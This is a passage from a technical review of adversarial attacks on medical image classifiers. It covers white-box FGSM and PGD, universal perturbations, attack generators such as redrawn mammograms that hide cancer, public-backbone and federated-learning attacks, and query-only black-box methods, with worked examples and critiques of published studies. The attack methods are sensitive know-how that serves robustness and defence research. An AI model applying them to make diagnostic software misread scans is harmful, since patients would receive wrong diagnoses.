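| PGD | 0.0% | 0.00 | 0.0% | 0.00 | 0.4% | 0.01 |

Taking more gradient steps strengthened the attack on the skin model, which classified 30% of images correctly after one step and almost none after 20.

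Fooling the chest X-ray model is less impressive than it looks from the accuracy figures, because the model was weak to begin with. Its AUC on unaltered images was 0.61, only a little better than chance. Its accuracy was 94%, probably largely because so few of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax.

Ma and colleagues also trained X-ray models with three and four classes. At the smaller budget of 0.3/255, FGSM reduced accuracy to 16%, 10% and 3% for two, three and four classes. They concluded that more classes make a model more vulnerable. Some of this effect would occur with any model, because an untargeted attack on four classes can succeed with any of three wrong answers. The four-class model was also less accurate before the attack, at 84%.

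All of these networks date from the 2010s, so their exact failure rates shouldn't be applied to newer diagnostic models. The same calculation works on any model trained with gradients, because such a model also has slopes for its pixels, but the damage those slopes allow has to be measured for each model.

### Are medical models easier to attack?

Ma and colleagues went further, claiming that medical models are much easier to attack than models for everyday photographs. They measured difficulty as the smallest budget at which nearly all attacks succeed. For their two-class medical models, that budget was below 1/255, while attacks on everyday photographs often need more than 8/255.

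The two figures measure different things. The second comes from another team's targeted attacks, which have to produce a chosen class, and a collection such as ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The medical attacks only had to change the model's answer to the other of two options. This must account for part of the eightfold difference, but we can't tell how much from the comparison.

They offered two explanations. The first was that medical images have complex textures, so large areas of the image affect the output. They considered this only a partial answer, since some everyday photographs have complex textures too. The second, which they thought more important, was that networks built for 1,000 kinds of object are too complex for a simple medical task. As evidence, they plotted the loss around individual images, and it rose far more steeply for medical images than for everyday ones.

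The steep loss fits their results but doesn't establish the cause. A direct test would be to train smaller networks on the same images and see whether they lose less accuracy under attack. If anything, the results of Paschali and colleagues suggest the opposite, since MobileNet, by far the most compact of their skin networks, lost the most accuracy. But they attacked it with transferred images, so this isn't a direct test either.

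Bortsova and colleagues answered the claim in 2021 by considering an attacker with no access to the target. They made attacks using a surrogate model, raised the budget in steps, and reported that the changes became visible before the attacks became very effective. On chest X-rays, the changes were already faintly visible at a budget of 0.02 on the -1 to 1 scale, about five times the one in the table above, yet the target's AUC had fallen only from 0.75 to about 0.56. They concluded that medical systems may not be very easy to attack without the model's weights.

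They also questioned the comparison between kinds of image, because the same budget was easier to see on X-rays than on retinal photographs or tissue slides. A low budget therefore doesn't necessarily mean a well-hidden attack. The paper's first authors judged visibility themselves, with a numerical similarity measure as a second check, and the team recommended a blinded study with medical experts.

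This reply limits the claim of Ma and colleagues to attackers who have the weights. It doesn't refute the claim for those attackers, because Bortsova and colleagues ran no white-box attacks. The reply also doesn't hold for every transfer attack. When the target and the surrogate were both retinal models that started from the same ImageNet weights and architecture, the same budget of 0.02 reduced the target's AUC to zero with almost imperceptible changes.

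In their survey, Dong and colleagues agree with the original claim and cite several works in support. It is clear from these two studies that white-box attacks on medical models succeed with tiny changes, but still unclear whether medical models are more vulnerable than others. Settling this would require comparing medical and non-medical models with the same architecture and number of classes, using attacks with the same goal and equally visible changes.

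Ma and colleagues found that their attacks were easy to detect. They trained a second classifier on the values in one of the network's last layers to tell altered images from clean ones, and it reached an AUC above 0.98 against all four attacks on all three tasks. The attacks had shifted the network's attention from the lesion to irrelevant areas, which left unusual values in those layers. But the team had made the altered images to fool only the diagnostic model. An attacker who also had the detector's weights could include its output in the loss and try to fool both. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence in this way is called an adaptive attack.

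### One pattern for many images

In the three-pixel model, the pattern (-0.03, +0.03, -0.03) lowers the score of every image by 0.27, provided no pixel hits the end of its range. It therefore changes any "diseased" result with a score below 0.27 to "healthy". If the model already classifies an image as "healthy", the pattern makes it more confident in that result.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found, in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, that one pattern can change a deep network's answer on many images. This was not obvious, because the network has different slopes for each image. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines a universal perturbation as a pattern v whose size stays within a set limit and which changes the model's answer, f(x + v) ≠ f(x), for at least a chosen share of images. That share, the fooling rate, counts changed answers whether or not the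 original answer was correct. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), patterns limited to 4% of the size of the image reached fooling rates of about 0.8 or more on everyday photographs.

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, applied the method to medical images. Their program starts with a blank pattern and goes through the training images in random order. For each image, it computes a small FGSM step on the target model and adds it to the pattern, keeping the pattern within the limit. The program requires the model's gradients until the pattern is finished.

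They tested seven architectures on three tasks: classifying seven kinds of skin lesion, classifying four classes of retinal cross-section (OCT) scan, and detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. They limited the change to 4% of the average image size for skin and X-rays and 6% for OCT. When the limit applied to each pixel, this allowed about 10 brightness steps out of 255 for skin and X-rays and 15 for OCT. The team judged such patterns almost imperceptible. Ma and colleagues needed one step or less when they could tailor the change to each image, so a reusable pattern seems to require a considerably larger change.

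The per-pixel patterns changed Inception V3's answer on 90% of skin images, 74% of OCT scans and 80% of X-rays. Random patterns of the same size changed its answer on 12%, 3% and 3%.

The fooling rate can mislead when a pattern sends nearly every image to one class. The OCT test set had four classes of equal size, so a pattern that makes the model always give the same answer changes about 75% of its answers, close to the observed rate. For chest X-rays, with two equal classes, the corresponding rate is 50%, which is what VGG16 and VGG19 scored. Hirano and colleagues describe these two architectures as relatively robust, but the 50% rate understates the clinical failure, because under the per-pixel patterns both models labelled most of the X-rays normal and so missed most of the pneumonia cases.

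Targeted patterns worked too, even at half the limit for skin images and X-rays. One made Inception V3 label 94% of skin images melanoma, compared with 12% under a random pattern. Another made it label 96% of X-rays normal, compared with 53% under a random pattern.

To attack these medical models, an attacker needed gradients from the right architecture, because a pattern made on one architecture worked much less well against another. Untargeted patterns made on Inception V3 changed, on average, about 45% of other networks' answers on skin images, 10% on X-rays and 2% on OCT scans. Targeted patterns did no better than no pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had earlier found that their patterns generalized well across networks. Hirano and colleagues suggest that the small number of classes and the greyscale images may explain the difference.

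The attacker's images seem easier to replace than the model. In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) generated working attack patterns from everyday photographs, without any medical images. The medical models they attacked had been pretrained on everyday photographs, as had most of the networks in this section.

Hirano and colleagues also tried to remove the weakness by retraining Inception V3 on a mixture of clean and altered images. They then computed a new pattern against the updated weights, and repeated the whole process five times. The fooling rate of the new patterns fell from 70% to 13% on OCT scans but only from 92% to 82% on skin images. On X-rays it fell from 82% to 47%, and by then the model labelled most of the altered images normal.

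## What does a gray-box attacker need to know beforehand?

An attack generator is a neural network, G, that takes in an image x and outputs a change G(x) made for that image, unlike a universal perturbation, which makes the same change to every image. The attacker submits x + G(x). This attack is gray-box in the generator sense. In the partial-knowledge sense, the attacker works from part of the model's design, such as a public network that the developer built on.

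### Training an attack generator

In the first stage, the attacker has the target's weights and a collection of suitable images. The attacker keeps the target fixed and adjusts the generator's own weights to minimize the average, over those images, of

-L(f(x + G(x)), y) + a · R(x + G(x)) + b · S(G(x))

L is the target's loss on the altered image, and it has a minus sign because the attacker wants the loss to be high. R is a penalty for looking artificial, usually computed with a second network called a discriminator, like the one in AdvGAN. S is a penalty for large changes, and the constants a and b set how much concealment matters compared with success. To enforce a strict limit ε on pixel changes, the attacker can instead build it into the generator's last layer. The tanh function outputs numbers between -1 and 1, so multiplying its output by ε keeps every pixel change within the limit.

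Only the L term involves the target. Adjusting one of the generator's weights requires calculating how fast the loss changes with that weight. By the chain rule, this rate is a sum over the pixels, where each pixel contributes the slope of the target's loss at that pixel multiplied by how fast the pixel changes with the weight. The loss slopes are the same pixel gradient that FGSM and PGD use, and computing them requires the target. The other factors depend only on the generator.

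In the second stage, the attacker runs a new image through G once. This requires no gradients, queries or labels, but the attacker must choose the goal before training G. To hide disease, for example, the attacker trains G on images of diseased patients.

Such a generator has very little to learn on the three-pixel model, because its best output is the same for every diseased patient. With ε = 0.03 on the 0–1 scale, that output is (-0.03, +0.03, -0.03), which lowers the score by 0.27.

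Now suppose the developer retrains the model and the third weight changes from 4 to -4. Suppose also that the bias changes to 1.6, so that the patient's score is still 0.20. The generator produces the same pattern as before, and the score changes by

2(-0.03) - 3(0.03) - 4(-0.03) = -0.03

The score is now 0.17, and the model still labels the patient "diseased". An attacker with the new weights would brighten the third pixel and get the full 0.27. The attacker with the old generator sees no outputs before sending the image, so they can't tell that the attack no longer works.

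An update doesn't always have this effect. If retraining had produced the weights (1.8, -3.1, 4.2), the old pattern would lower the score by 0.273, slightly more than before. The pattern becomes less effective when slopes change sign. In a deep network, retraining could reverse some slopes on some images and leave others unchanged, so a generator would probably lose effectiveness gradually.

### Zhou and colleagues' redrawn mammograms

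Medical experiments with generators are rare. The best known is *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021). They used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women to develop a classifier that separates cancer from negative cases, then trained two generators to make it misclassify images. One redraws a mammogram with cancer to look negative, and the other does the reverse. Both are U-Nets that output a complete new image.

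On the unaltered test images, the classifier had an AUC of 0.82. It detected 44 of 74 cancers and correctly classified 319 of 364 negative images. After the generators redrew the images, it called 42 of those 44 cancers negative (95.5%) and 209 of those 319 negative images positive (65.5%). Overall, redrawing reversed 251 of 363 correct classifications (69.1%). Hiding cancer may have been easier than faking it partly because the classifier already tended to call images negative.

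The model's AUC on the redrawn images is 0.06 when measured against the patients' real conditions. Zhou and colleagues report 0.94 because they swapped the labels, so that a mammogram with its cancer removed counted as negative.

Five breast-imaging specialists then looked at 436 images, half of them redrawn, and marked each as real, not real or unsure. They studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its fake counterpart and the difference between them, before judging 440 new images.

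| Reader (years of experience) | Fakes spotted, before → after training | Real images accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

The share of fakes a reader spotted means little without the share of real images they accepted. Reader 5 spotted 44% of the fakes before training but accepted only 61% of the real images, which is barely better than guessing. Reader 4 was much better at telling fakes from real images, despite having about half the experience of Reader 1. The training clearly helped only Reader 3, since Reader 2 also became more suspicious of real images. The readers did not have to make a diagnosis, and they saw the images at reduced resolution.

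Dong and colleagues list this study as gray-box, but it fits their definition only loosely. The generator's loss has one term that rewards images the discriminator accepts as real examples of the opposite class, and another that penalizes the squared difference from the original image. Neither term includes the output of the diagnostic classifier being attacked. Zhou and colleagues did use that classifier's trained weights to initialize the discriminator, with a new last layer, to speed up training. They then trained the discriminator further, updating its early layers at a tenth of the rate of the later ones, so these layers may have stayed close to the target's.

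As in a gray-box attack, the researchers therefore used the target's weights only beforehand, but they never trained the generator directly on the target's errors. Starting the discriminator from the public version of the same network, VGG11, would show how much the target's weights contributed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train such generators on mammograms from elsewhere.

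The generators also have no perturbation budget. They can change any pixel by any amount and are meant to add or remove cancerous tissue. Bortsova and colleagues would call this a manipulation, not an adversarial attack, so the 69.1% is not comparable with success rates for attacks that do not change the visible diagnosis.

### Keeping the change near the lesion

The feature-space-restricted attention attack (2022) is closer to the generator definition. According to Dong and colleagues, its developers added two restrictions to the generator's training. The first keeps the altered image near the target's decision boundary, measured in the values the network computes inside its layers. The second uses an attention map, which marks the areas that matter most to the classification, to concentrate the change on the lesion. Dong and colleagues report that the attack was tested on X-rays, retinal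 photographs and skin images.

These restrictions address a weakness that Ma and colleagues found in ordinary attacks, which left unusual values in the network's last layers and were easy to detect. An image that only just crosses the boundary should produce less unusual values there, but a small update to the model may be more likely to defeat it. If an attack leaves the three-pixel model's score at -0.01, an update that adds 0.02 to the bias restores the correct label. A generator that aims close to the boundary could therefore stop working sooner, although this would need testing on real models.

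A no-box attack can also concentrate its changes on the lesion. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a generator against a surrogate model. It outlines the lesion with a separate network and discards any change outside the outline. Training that network requires images with lesions already marked, so this attacker needs less knowledge of the target model but more medical data.

### Knowing the architecture or the preprocessing

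An attacker who knows the architecture of the three-pixel model must still guess among eight combinations of signs. Knowing the architecture helps if the attacker can train a similar model, because a pattern made on a model with the target's architecture tends to work better, as Hirano and colleagues found.

Preprocessing can matter just as much. In some X-ray files, high numbers mean dark pixels, and the software reverses them before the image reaches the model. Suppose the three-pixel model gets its images from such software, and an attacker who doesn't know this adds (-0.03, +0.03, -0.03) to the stored file. The model receives the opposite pattern, and the score rises by 0.27, further toward the correct diagnosis. An attacker who knew about the reversal could correct for it, but only if they already had a working pattern.

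### A public backbone under a private model

A copy of part of the model is much more useful. Many developers start from a backbone, a large network that someone else has trained on a broad collection of images and published. The backbone turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and the developer trains a small classifier, or head, to turn the features into a diagnosis. The attacker can download the original backbone whether the developer freezes it, leaving its weights as published, or fine-tunes it by training those weights further.

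Suppose the three-pixel model is split in the same way, with a public backbone that computes two features, u = 2x₁ - 3x₂ and v = 4x₃, and a private head that computes the score as u + v - 0.8. With the backbone, the attacker can work out how to raise or lower u by up to 0.15 and v by up to 0.12, the most the budget allows. But the attacker doesn't know whether the head counts each feature for or against disease, and so has to guess which way to move each one to get a particular diagnosis. There are four combinations to guess from instead of eight, and still only one changes the diagnosis.

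Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, tested how far this kind of disturbance goes. Their "backbone attack" is PGD with a different loss:

1 - cos(B(x'), B(x))

B(x) is the feature list for the original image, and B(x') is the list for the altered one. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge, so raising this loss pushes the features away from their original direction. The slope of this loss is zero at the original image, so the attack begins with a small random change.

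The team trained 352 models from 21 public backbones on four collections of everyday images. They also tried attacks through proxy models, which they trained from the same backbone as the target but with different choices, in about 20,000 combinations of proxy and target. A wrong guess about whether the developer had fine-tuned the whole model or only the head weakened these attacks most, followed by using the wrong dataset. The number of layers in the head mattered least. Proxy attacks came close to white-box strength when the developer had trained only the target's head, and were much weaker after full fine-tuning. The backbone attack, which needs none of this information, did better than almost all the proxies.

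Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that having the backbone's weights helps an attacker as much as knowing everything about the target's training except its weights. Their test doesn't fully separate the two, because the attacker with knowledge of the training uses a proxy trained from the same backbone, so both attackers benefit from it. Their comparison with strong black-box attacks also favors the backbone attack, because they allowed its competitor only 10 queries per image. By their own account, such methods typically need between 1,000 and 100,000.

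Their experiments included no medical images, and the proxy attacks were weaker on the two most specialized collections, pets and flowers. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) also used general images. It showed that an attacker with a public backbone and no knowledge of the models built on it could make a single perturbation that disrupted classification, image captioning, segmentation and other tasks.

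Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to medical images in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*. Pathology software often cuts a microscope slide into small tiles and runs each through a backbone. The team used UNI2-h, a public pathology backbone, to compute one fixed pattern meant to push any tile's features away from their original values. The computation used 900 tiles of bowel tissue and took about 13 minutes on a desktop computer. The budget was 20 on the 0–255 scale, about twice what Hirano and colleagues allowed for skin images and X-rays.

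To measure the damage, they trained a simple linear classifier on UNI2-h's features to recognize nine types of tissue. The attack never used this classifier. Its accuracy on new tiles was 97.37% without the pattern and 12.27% with it, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine types. Random noise within the same budget had a negligible effect. An attack that did use the classifier's weights and tailored the change to each tile reduced accuracy to zero, only about 12 percentage points lower.

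The errors also fit the two-feature example. The pattern spread the classifier's probabilities over the wrong tissue types rather than pushing the tiles consistently towards any one of them. This is enough for an attacker who wants the software to fail, but less useful to one who needs a cancer to look healthy.

An attacker may also be wrong about which backbone the developer chose. Wang and colleagues added the UNI2-h pattern to tiles for classifiers built on other public pathology backbones. Accuracy fell from 97.23% to 25.52% with Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% with Prov-GigaPath. An attacker who is unsure of the backbone can switch between several while computing the pattern. Using more backbones made the effect more even across those left out of the computation, but weaker on each one included. On a different collection of tumour tiles, the original pattern lowered accuracy by only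 about 20%.

This attack may also depend on preprocessing. These backbones divide each tile into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, and the pattern often has a visible grid that lines up with them. If the software cut or resized the tiles differently, the grid would no longer line up and the pattern might lose much of its effect.

Wang and colleagues tested only frozen public backbones with linear classifiers they had trained, on single tiles, but they argue from these results that even proprietary, regulated products are at risk. They expect software that combines tiles into a whole-slide diagnosis to fail too, but leave testing it to future work. Full fine-tuning could also protect a product, since it weakened the proxy attacks on everyday images. The risk is therefore clearest for a developer who leaves a public backbone unchanged and trains only the classifier.

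### A hospital inside a federated network

In federated learning, several hospitals train a model together without sharing their images. A central server sends the current model to each hospital, which trains it on its own images and returns the updated weights. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more images, and sends out the result for the next round.

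Every participant has the shared model's weights. If the hospitals all use that model for diagnosis, a dishonest participant is a white-box attacker. If each hospital adapts the model to its own patients, the attacker has only partial access, through a model similar to the victim's. A hospital that has left the network keeps an old version, and its attacks may become less effective over time, like those from an old generator.

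*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of attacker, a current or former participant who knows the task and has their own data and model. It argues that the threat is more realistic than poisoning a federated model, because research on poisoning often assumes that the attacker controls 10% to 25% of the participants, while this attack needs only one participant.

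They measure transferability by how much the loss on an adversarial example differs between the attacker's model, with weights w_A, and the victim's, with weights w_V. If the loss changes smoothly with the weights, then

|loss on attacker's model - loss on victim's model| ≤ ι · ‖w_A - w_V‖

where ι is a constant and the last factor is the distance between the two sets of weights. They then derive a limit on that distance that depends on how much the two participants' data differ, in particular their shares of each class. Two hospitals with a similar mix of diagnoses should end up with similar models, and an attack made on one should work on the other.

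The result is less reassuring for hospitals with different patients. It is an upper limit, so their models may still fail together. The measure can also mislead. With all its weights and its bias tripled, the victim's three-pixel model would go from a score of 0.60 to -0.21 under the usual pattern, a more confident error than the -0.07 on the attacker's model. Xiong and colleagues would count the difference in losses as weaker transfer, even though the attack would have worked better. The class shares also don't capture differences between scanners, which may matter a great deal between hospitals.

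Their analysis covers federated learning in general, from phone keyboards to credit models. In *MedFedPure*, Karami, Nemati and colleagues (2025) tested a federated system that detects brain tumours on MRI scans. Each hospital's model combined three ResNet-18 networks and adapted to local data. The attacker used PGD with full knowledge of the model's weights. Karami and colleagues don't describe this attacker as a participating hospital, but a participant would be well placed to get most of that knowledge.

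The attack left the system with 49.50% accuracy, about the same as guessing on a two-class task. Ma and colleagues' PGD attacks had reduced accuracy almost to zero, so this attack may have been weaker, or the classifier may already have been partly protected. Personalized adversarial training, in which each participant also trains on attacked images, offers such protection. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, credits it with a 60% gain in robustness against attacks from inside a federated network.

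Karami and colleagues added a detector that flags suspicious scans and an image generator that cleans them before diagnosis. Accuracy under attack rose to 87.33%, and accuracy on clean scans was 97.67%. However, the attack they define uses only the classifier's gradients, so the 87.33% doesn't measure how well the system would withstand an adaptive attack by a participant who also knew the detector and the cleaning step.

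## How does a black-box attack work from queries alone?

A black-box attacker can't compute a gradient, but can measure one. The attacker brightens a pixel slightly and submits the image, then darkens the same pixel by the same amount and submits it again. If h is the size of the nudge, the two outputs give the slope for that pixel:

slope ≈ (output with the pixel raised by h - output with the pixel lowered by h) / 2h

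This is zeroth-order optimization, which uses only the values of a function and never its derivatives. On the three-pixel model, with h = 0.01 on the 0–1 scale, six queries return these probabilities of disease:

| Pixel | Raised by 0.01 | Lowered by 0.01 | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5548 | 0.5449 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.5424 | 0.5572 | -0.74 |
| Third | 0.5597 | 0.5399 | 0.99 |

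The slopes have the same signs as the hidden weights, 2, -3 and 4. To get the answer "healthy", an attacker moves each pixel against its slope. With ε = 0.03, this gives (0.47, 0.43, 0.27), the same image the white-box attacker found.

At two queries per pixel, estimating one gradient for a 224-by-224 greyscale image takes 100,352 queries, and 20 steps of PGD would take about two million. Nudging each pixel in only one direction and comparing the result with the unaltered image halves the number of queries but gives less accurate slopes.

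The output also needs enough decimal places to show small changes. In the linear model with 50,176 weights of average size 0.01, moving one pixel up and down by one brightness step changes a probability near 0.87 by less than 0.00001. An interface that rounds to four decimals would usually return the same number both times.

### Nudging every pixel at once

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, replaced the single-pixel nudge with random patterns that cover the whole image. Each pattern u costs two queries, one with a small multiple of it added (σu) and one with the same amount subtracted. The attacker multiplies each pattern by the difference it made to the output, then averages over n patterns:

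gradient ≈ 1/(2nσ) × the sum of [P(x + σuᵢ) - P(x - σuᵢ)] uᵢ

Here P is the probability of the class that the attacker cares about.

For three pixels, two patterns may be enough. The pattern (+1, +1, +1) has a slope of about 0.74 and (+1, -1, +1) has one of about 2.23. Multiplying each pattern by its slope and averaging gives roughly (1.49, -0.74, 1.49). The sizes are wrong but all three signs are right, after four queries instead of six. That was partly luck: with (+1, +1, -1) as the second pattern, the estimate would have had the wrong sign for the first pixel. (Ilyas and colleagues draw their patterns from a normal distribution, but patterns of +1 and -1 make the arithmetic easier.)

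In a large image, an attacker can lower the score even with many wrong signs. Suppose the 50,176 weights of the linear model all have the same size. An estimate from fifty random patterns, which take 100 queries, then gets only about 51.3% of the signs right. Changing each pixel by one brightness step according to this estimate still lowers the score by about 0.05, more than five times the typical effect of random changes. Using the exact gradient would lower it by 1.97, but measuring that gradient pixel by pixel takes a thousand times as many queries.

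Ilyas and colleagues run PGD with the estimated gradient instead of the real one. They report that this takes 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier attacks that estimated the gradient one pixel at a time, as Chen and colleagues did in *ZOO*.

### Random search and evolutionary search

An attacker can also use random search, which doesn't need slopes. The attacker tries a change and keeps it if the output moves in the desired direction. On the three-pixel model, darkening the first pixel by 0.03 lowers the probability of disease from 0.55 to 0.53, so the attacker keeps that change. Darkening the second pixel raises the probability, so the attacker brightens it instead. Darkening the third brings the score to -0.07, and the fourth query returns "healthy".

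Single-pixel changes are too weak for a query-based search to work quickly on a full-size image, so most methods change larger patterns, such as square patches or smooth waves. Evolutionary search works with a population of candidate changes, as in the one-pixel attack by Tsai and colleagues. *Attacking medical images with minimal noise* also used differential evolution to change as few pixels as possible in chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs.

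The better approach depends on the attacker's aim. According to Suya and colleagues, gradient estimation does better on deep networks when the attacker wants the smallest possible change. Search tends to do better when the attacker has a fixed limit on the change, especially a limit on each pixel. Search also works on models that have no usable gradient to estimate.

### Probabilities, top scores and labels

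Both approaches need an output that changes slightly when the image does. Ilyas and colleagues measured what happens when the target model returns less information, using an Inception V3 network for everyday photographs. For each image, they picked a wrong class at random and tried to make the network predict it within a budget of 0.05, apparently on the 0–1 scale.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
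|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

A commercial image classifier cited in the paper charged $2.40 or more per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At $2.40, the median attack would cost about $22 if the attacker sees all the probabilities, $113 with only the top one and $6,500 with only the label.

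When only the top score is visible, the attacker can't see the chosen class's probability for the original image, because another class scores higher. The attack therefore starts from a different image that already belongs to the chosen class. It moves this image step by step toward the original, adjusting it so that the chosen class stays on top, until the difference between the two images fits the budget.

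An attacker who sees only the label can compute a score by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the model returns the label the attacker wants. In the three-pixel model, if the noise moves each pixel by up to 0.1, the model labels about 27% of noisy copies of the original image "healthy". Raising the second pixel by 0.03 increases the share to 37%, so the attacker learns that brightening this pixel helps. With 100 copies, each share is uncertain by four or five percentage points, which is barely precise enough to detect a difference that would be visible from a single query if the model returned probabilities.

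These query counts don't carry over directly to diagnosis. With a two-class model, the restriction in the middle row of the table makes no difference, because the top score reveals both probabilities. Changing a two-class model's answer is also much easier than forcing a model to pick one chosen class out of 1,000.

The gaps between the rows also reflect how much work researchers have put into each setting. Suya and colleagues adapted strong attacks to the top-score setting and got the best results there so far, but the best label-only attacks still did better. A lack of information can't explain this shortfall, because an attacker who sees top scores can always ignore them and use only the label.

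Other label-only attacks look for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest, without estimating a score. In the three-pixel model, an attacker who darkens all the pixels together reaches "healthy" at a distance of 0.067. The attacker then flips the direction of the second pixel and sends one query at that distance. The answer is still "healthy", so the boundary may be closer in the new direction. Repeatedly halving the search interval places it at about 0.022. Flipping either of the other pixels and querying at 0.022 gives "diseased", so the attacker rejects each of those flips after one query.

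RayS, a published attack of this kind, needs only several hundred queries on everyday photographs but far more on some breast ultrasound images, according to *Semantic-Aware Adaptive Binary Search for Hard-Label Black-Box Attack* (2024). That study modified RayS to measure the distance to the boundary only roughly until it gets close to the budget, and to concentrate its later, finer changes on the tumour and the surrounding breast tissue. On a collection of 3,378 images, the modified attack fooled five models in 99.52% to 100% of attempts, with 24% fewer queries on average than RayS.

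The success rate is less alarming because the limit on pixel changes was 0.3. If that is on the usual 0–1 scale, the attack could change a pixel by up to 76 brightness steps out of 255. The study describes the changes as imperceptible, but the limit is far looser than the single step that Ma and colleagues needed with the target's gradients.

Label-only methods could also apply to a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written question and answers in words. An attacker with only query access could ask a yes-or-no question about a finding and treat the answer as a label. If the model sometimes answers the same question differently, the attacker would need extra queries to repeat it.

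### Training a substitute on the target's answers

Instead of spending queries on each image, an attacker can spend them on building a surrogate. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, called a surrogate trained on the target's own answers a substitute. Their attacker sees only labels and proceeds as follows:

1. Collect a small set of images of the right kind.
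2. Submit them to the target and record the labels.
3. Train the substitute on these images and labels.
4. From each image, make a new one by moving every pixel a small step (0.1 on the 0–1 scale), up or down according to the sign of its slope in the substitute.
5. Submit the new images, add them to the set and train again.

The fourth step queries the target on images where the substitute's output changes fastest, because the target's labels are most useful there. When the team used random noise to choose the extra images, the substitutes failed to learn. Each round doubles the set, so six rounds turn 100 images into 6,400 labelled ones.

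"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" tested the attack on a handwritten-digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. The researchers supplied the training digits, but the service chose and trained the model and showed them only its labels. The target classified about 95% of digits correctly. A substitute model that began with 150 digits from a standard test set reached 81% accuracy, and one that began with 100 digits the team had written on a trackpad reached 67%. FGSM images made on the first substitute fooled the target 84.24% of the time, and those made on the second fooled it 78.72% of the time.

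The budget was again 0.3 on the 0–1 scale. People can still read a black-and-white digit after a change of that size, but the change would be very visible on an X-ray.

A substitute, like Sun and colleagues' weak surrogates, doesn't have to be an accurate classifier. On traffic signs, images made with a 60%-accurate substitute transferred at least as well as those made with two 71%-accurate ones. The choice of architecture seems to matter more than Papernot and colleagues suggest in calling its effect limited. Success ranged from 43% to 76% across the nine architectures they tried on digits, and fell most when they removed the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns.

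Once the substitute is trained, the attacker can alter any number of images without another query. Against a hospital's model, this would be a big advantage over attacks that need new queries for each patient. However, the digit images had only 784 pixels each, and a substitute for a diagnostic model might need far more than the 6,400 queries used for the digits.

AmdGAN, a 2022 attack generator by Wang and colleagues, applies the substitute-model approach to medical images. It trains its substitute by knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. If those outputs are probabilities, each query gives the substitute more information than a label would. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99 both mean "diseased", but only 0.55 shows that the image is close to the decision boundary. Dong and colleagues list seven kinds of medical image on which the attack was tested,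 including CT, ultrasound and microscopy. They say it uses multiple queries but don't give a number.

Attackers can also combine a surrogate model with queries to the target, which Suya and colleagues call a hybrid attack. The surrogate provides a good starting image or good directions to try, and the attacker then queries the target to complete the attack.

### Changing scanner settings instead of pixels

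An attacker can save queries by changing fewer variables. An ultrasound scanner builds its picture from echoes, and software settings control how the picture looks. Byra, Styczynski and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks on deep learning models for fatty liver disease classification*, altered three of these settings instead of changing pixels directly. One compensates for sound weakening as it passes through tissue, and the other two set the faintest and loudest echoes distinguishable in the picture.

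The attack uses the same method as in the three-pixel model. It nudges each setting up and down, compares the two losses, and moves each setting a fixed step in the direction that increases the loss. It stops when the label changes or when the settings reach limits that the team chose to keep the changes small.

The classifier, which detects fatty liver disease, correctly classified 27 of 33 patients. The attack reversed 13 of those 27 correct answers, or 48%. In the other 14 cases, the settings reached their limits without changing the label.

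Byra and colleagues don't report how many queries their attack took, but their step sizes allow an estimate. Each round takes six queries for the slopes and one to check the label. If no slope changes sign, every setting reaches its limit within ten rounds, so a failed attack would take about 70 queries. One successful attack moved the tissue setting from 0.9 to 1.05 in steps of 0.05 and could have taken just three rounds.

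Besides queries, however, the attacker needs the raw echo data and control over the software that turns it into a picture. An outsider who sends finished images to a diagnostic service wouldn't have either. The classifier's training data also included these 33 patients' images at the original settings, so the success rate could be different on new patients. The result may matter more as a warning about accidental misclassification, which the team also raises, because clinicians routinely change scanner settings.

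### One pattern from millions of queries

Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, used random search to make universal perturbations for the same three tasks that Hirano and colleagues had attacked with gradients. Their program starts with a blank pattern and, in each round, adds a small amount of a randomly chosen smooth wave. It keeps the change if it lowers the model's average confidence in its original answers over a set of images. Otherwise, it tries subtracting the wave.

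They limited the patterns to 4% of the average image size for skin images and X-rays and 8% for retinal (OCT) scans. With the limit applied to each pixel, the share of answers that changed on new images was:

| Target model | Skin | OCT | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 66% | 45% | 44% |
| ResNet-50 | 34% | 69% | 51% |
| VGG16 | 39% | 75% | 50% |
| Random patterns, all three models | 4–10% | 2–4% | 2–6% |

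When they limited the overall size of the pattern instead of each pixel, the rates on skin images rose to between 72% and 79%.

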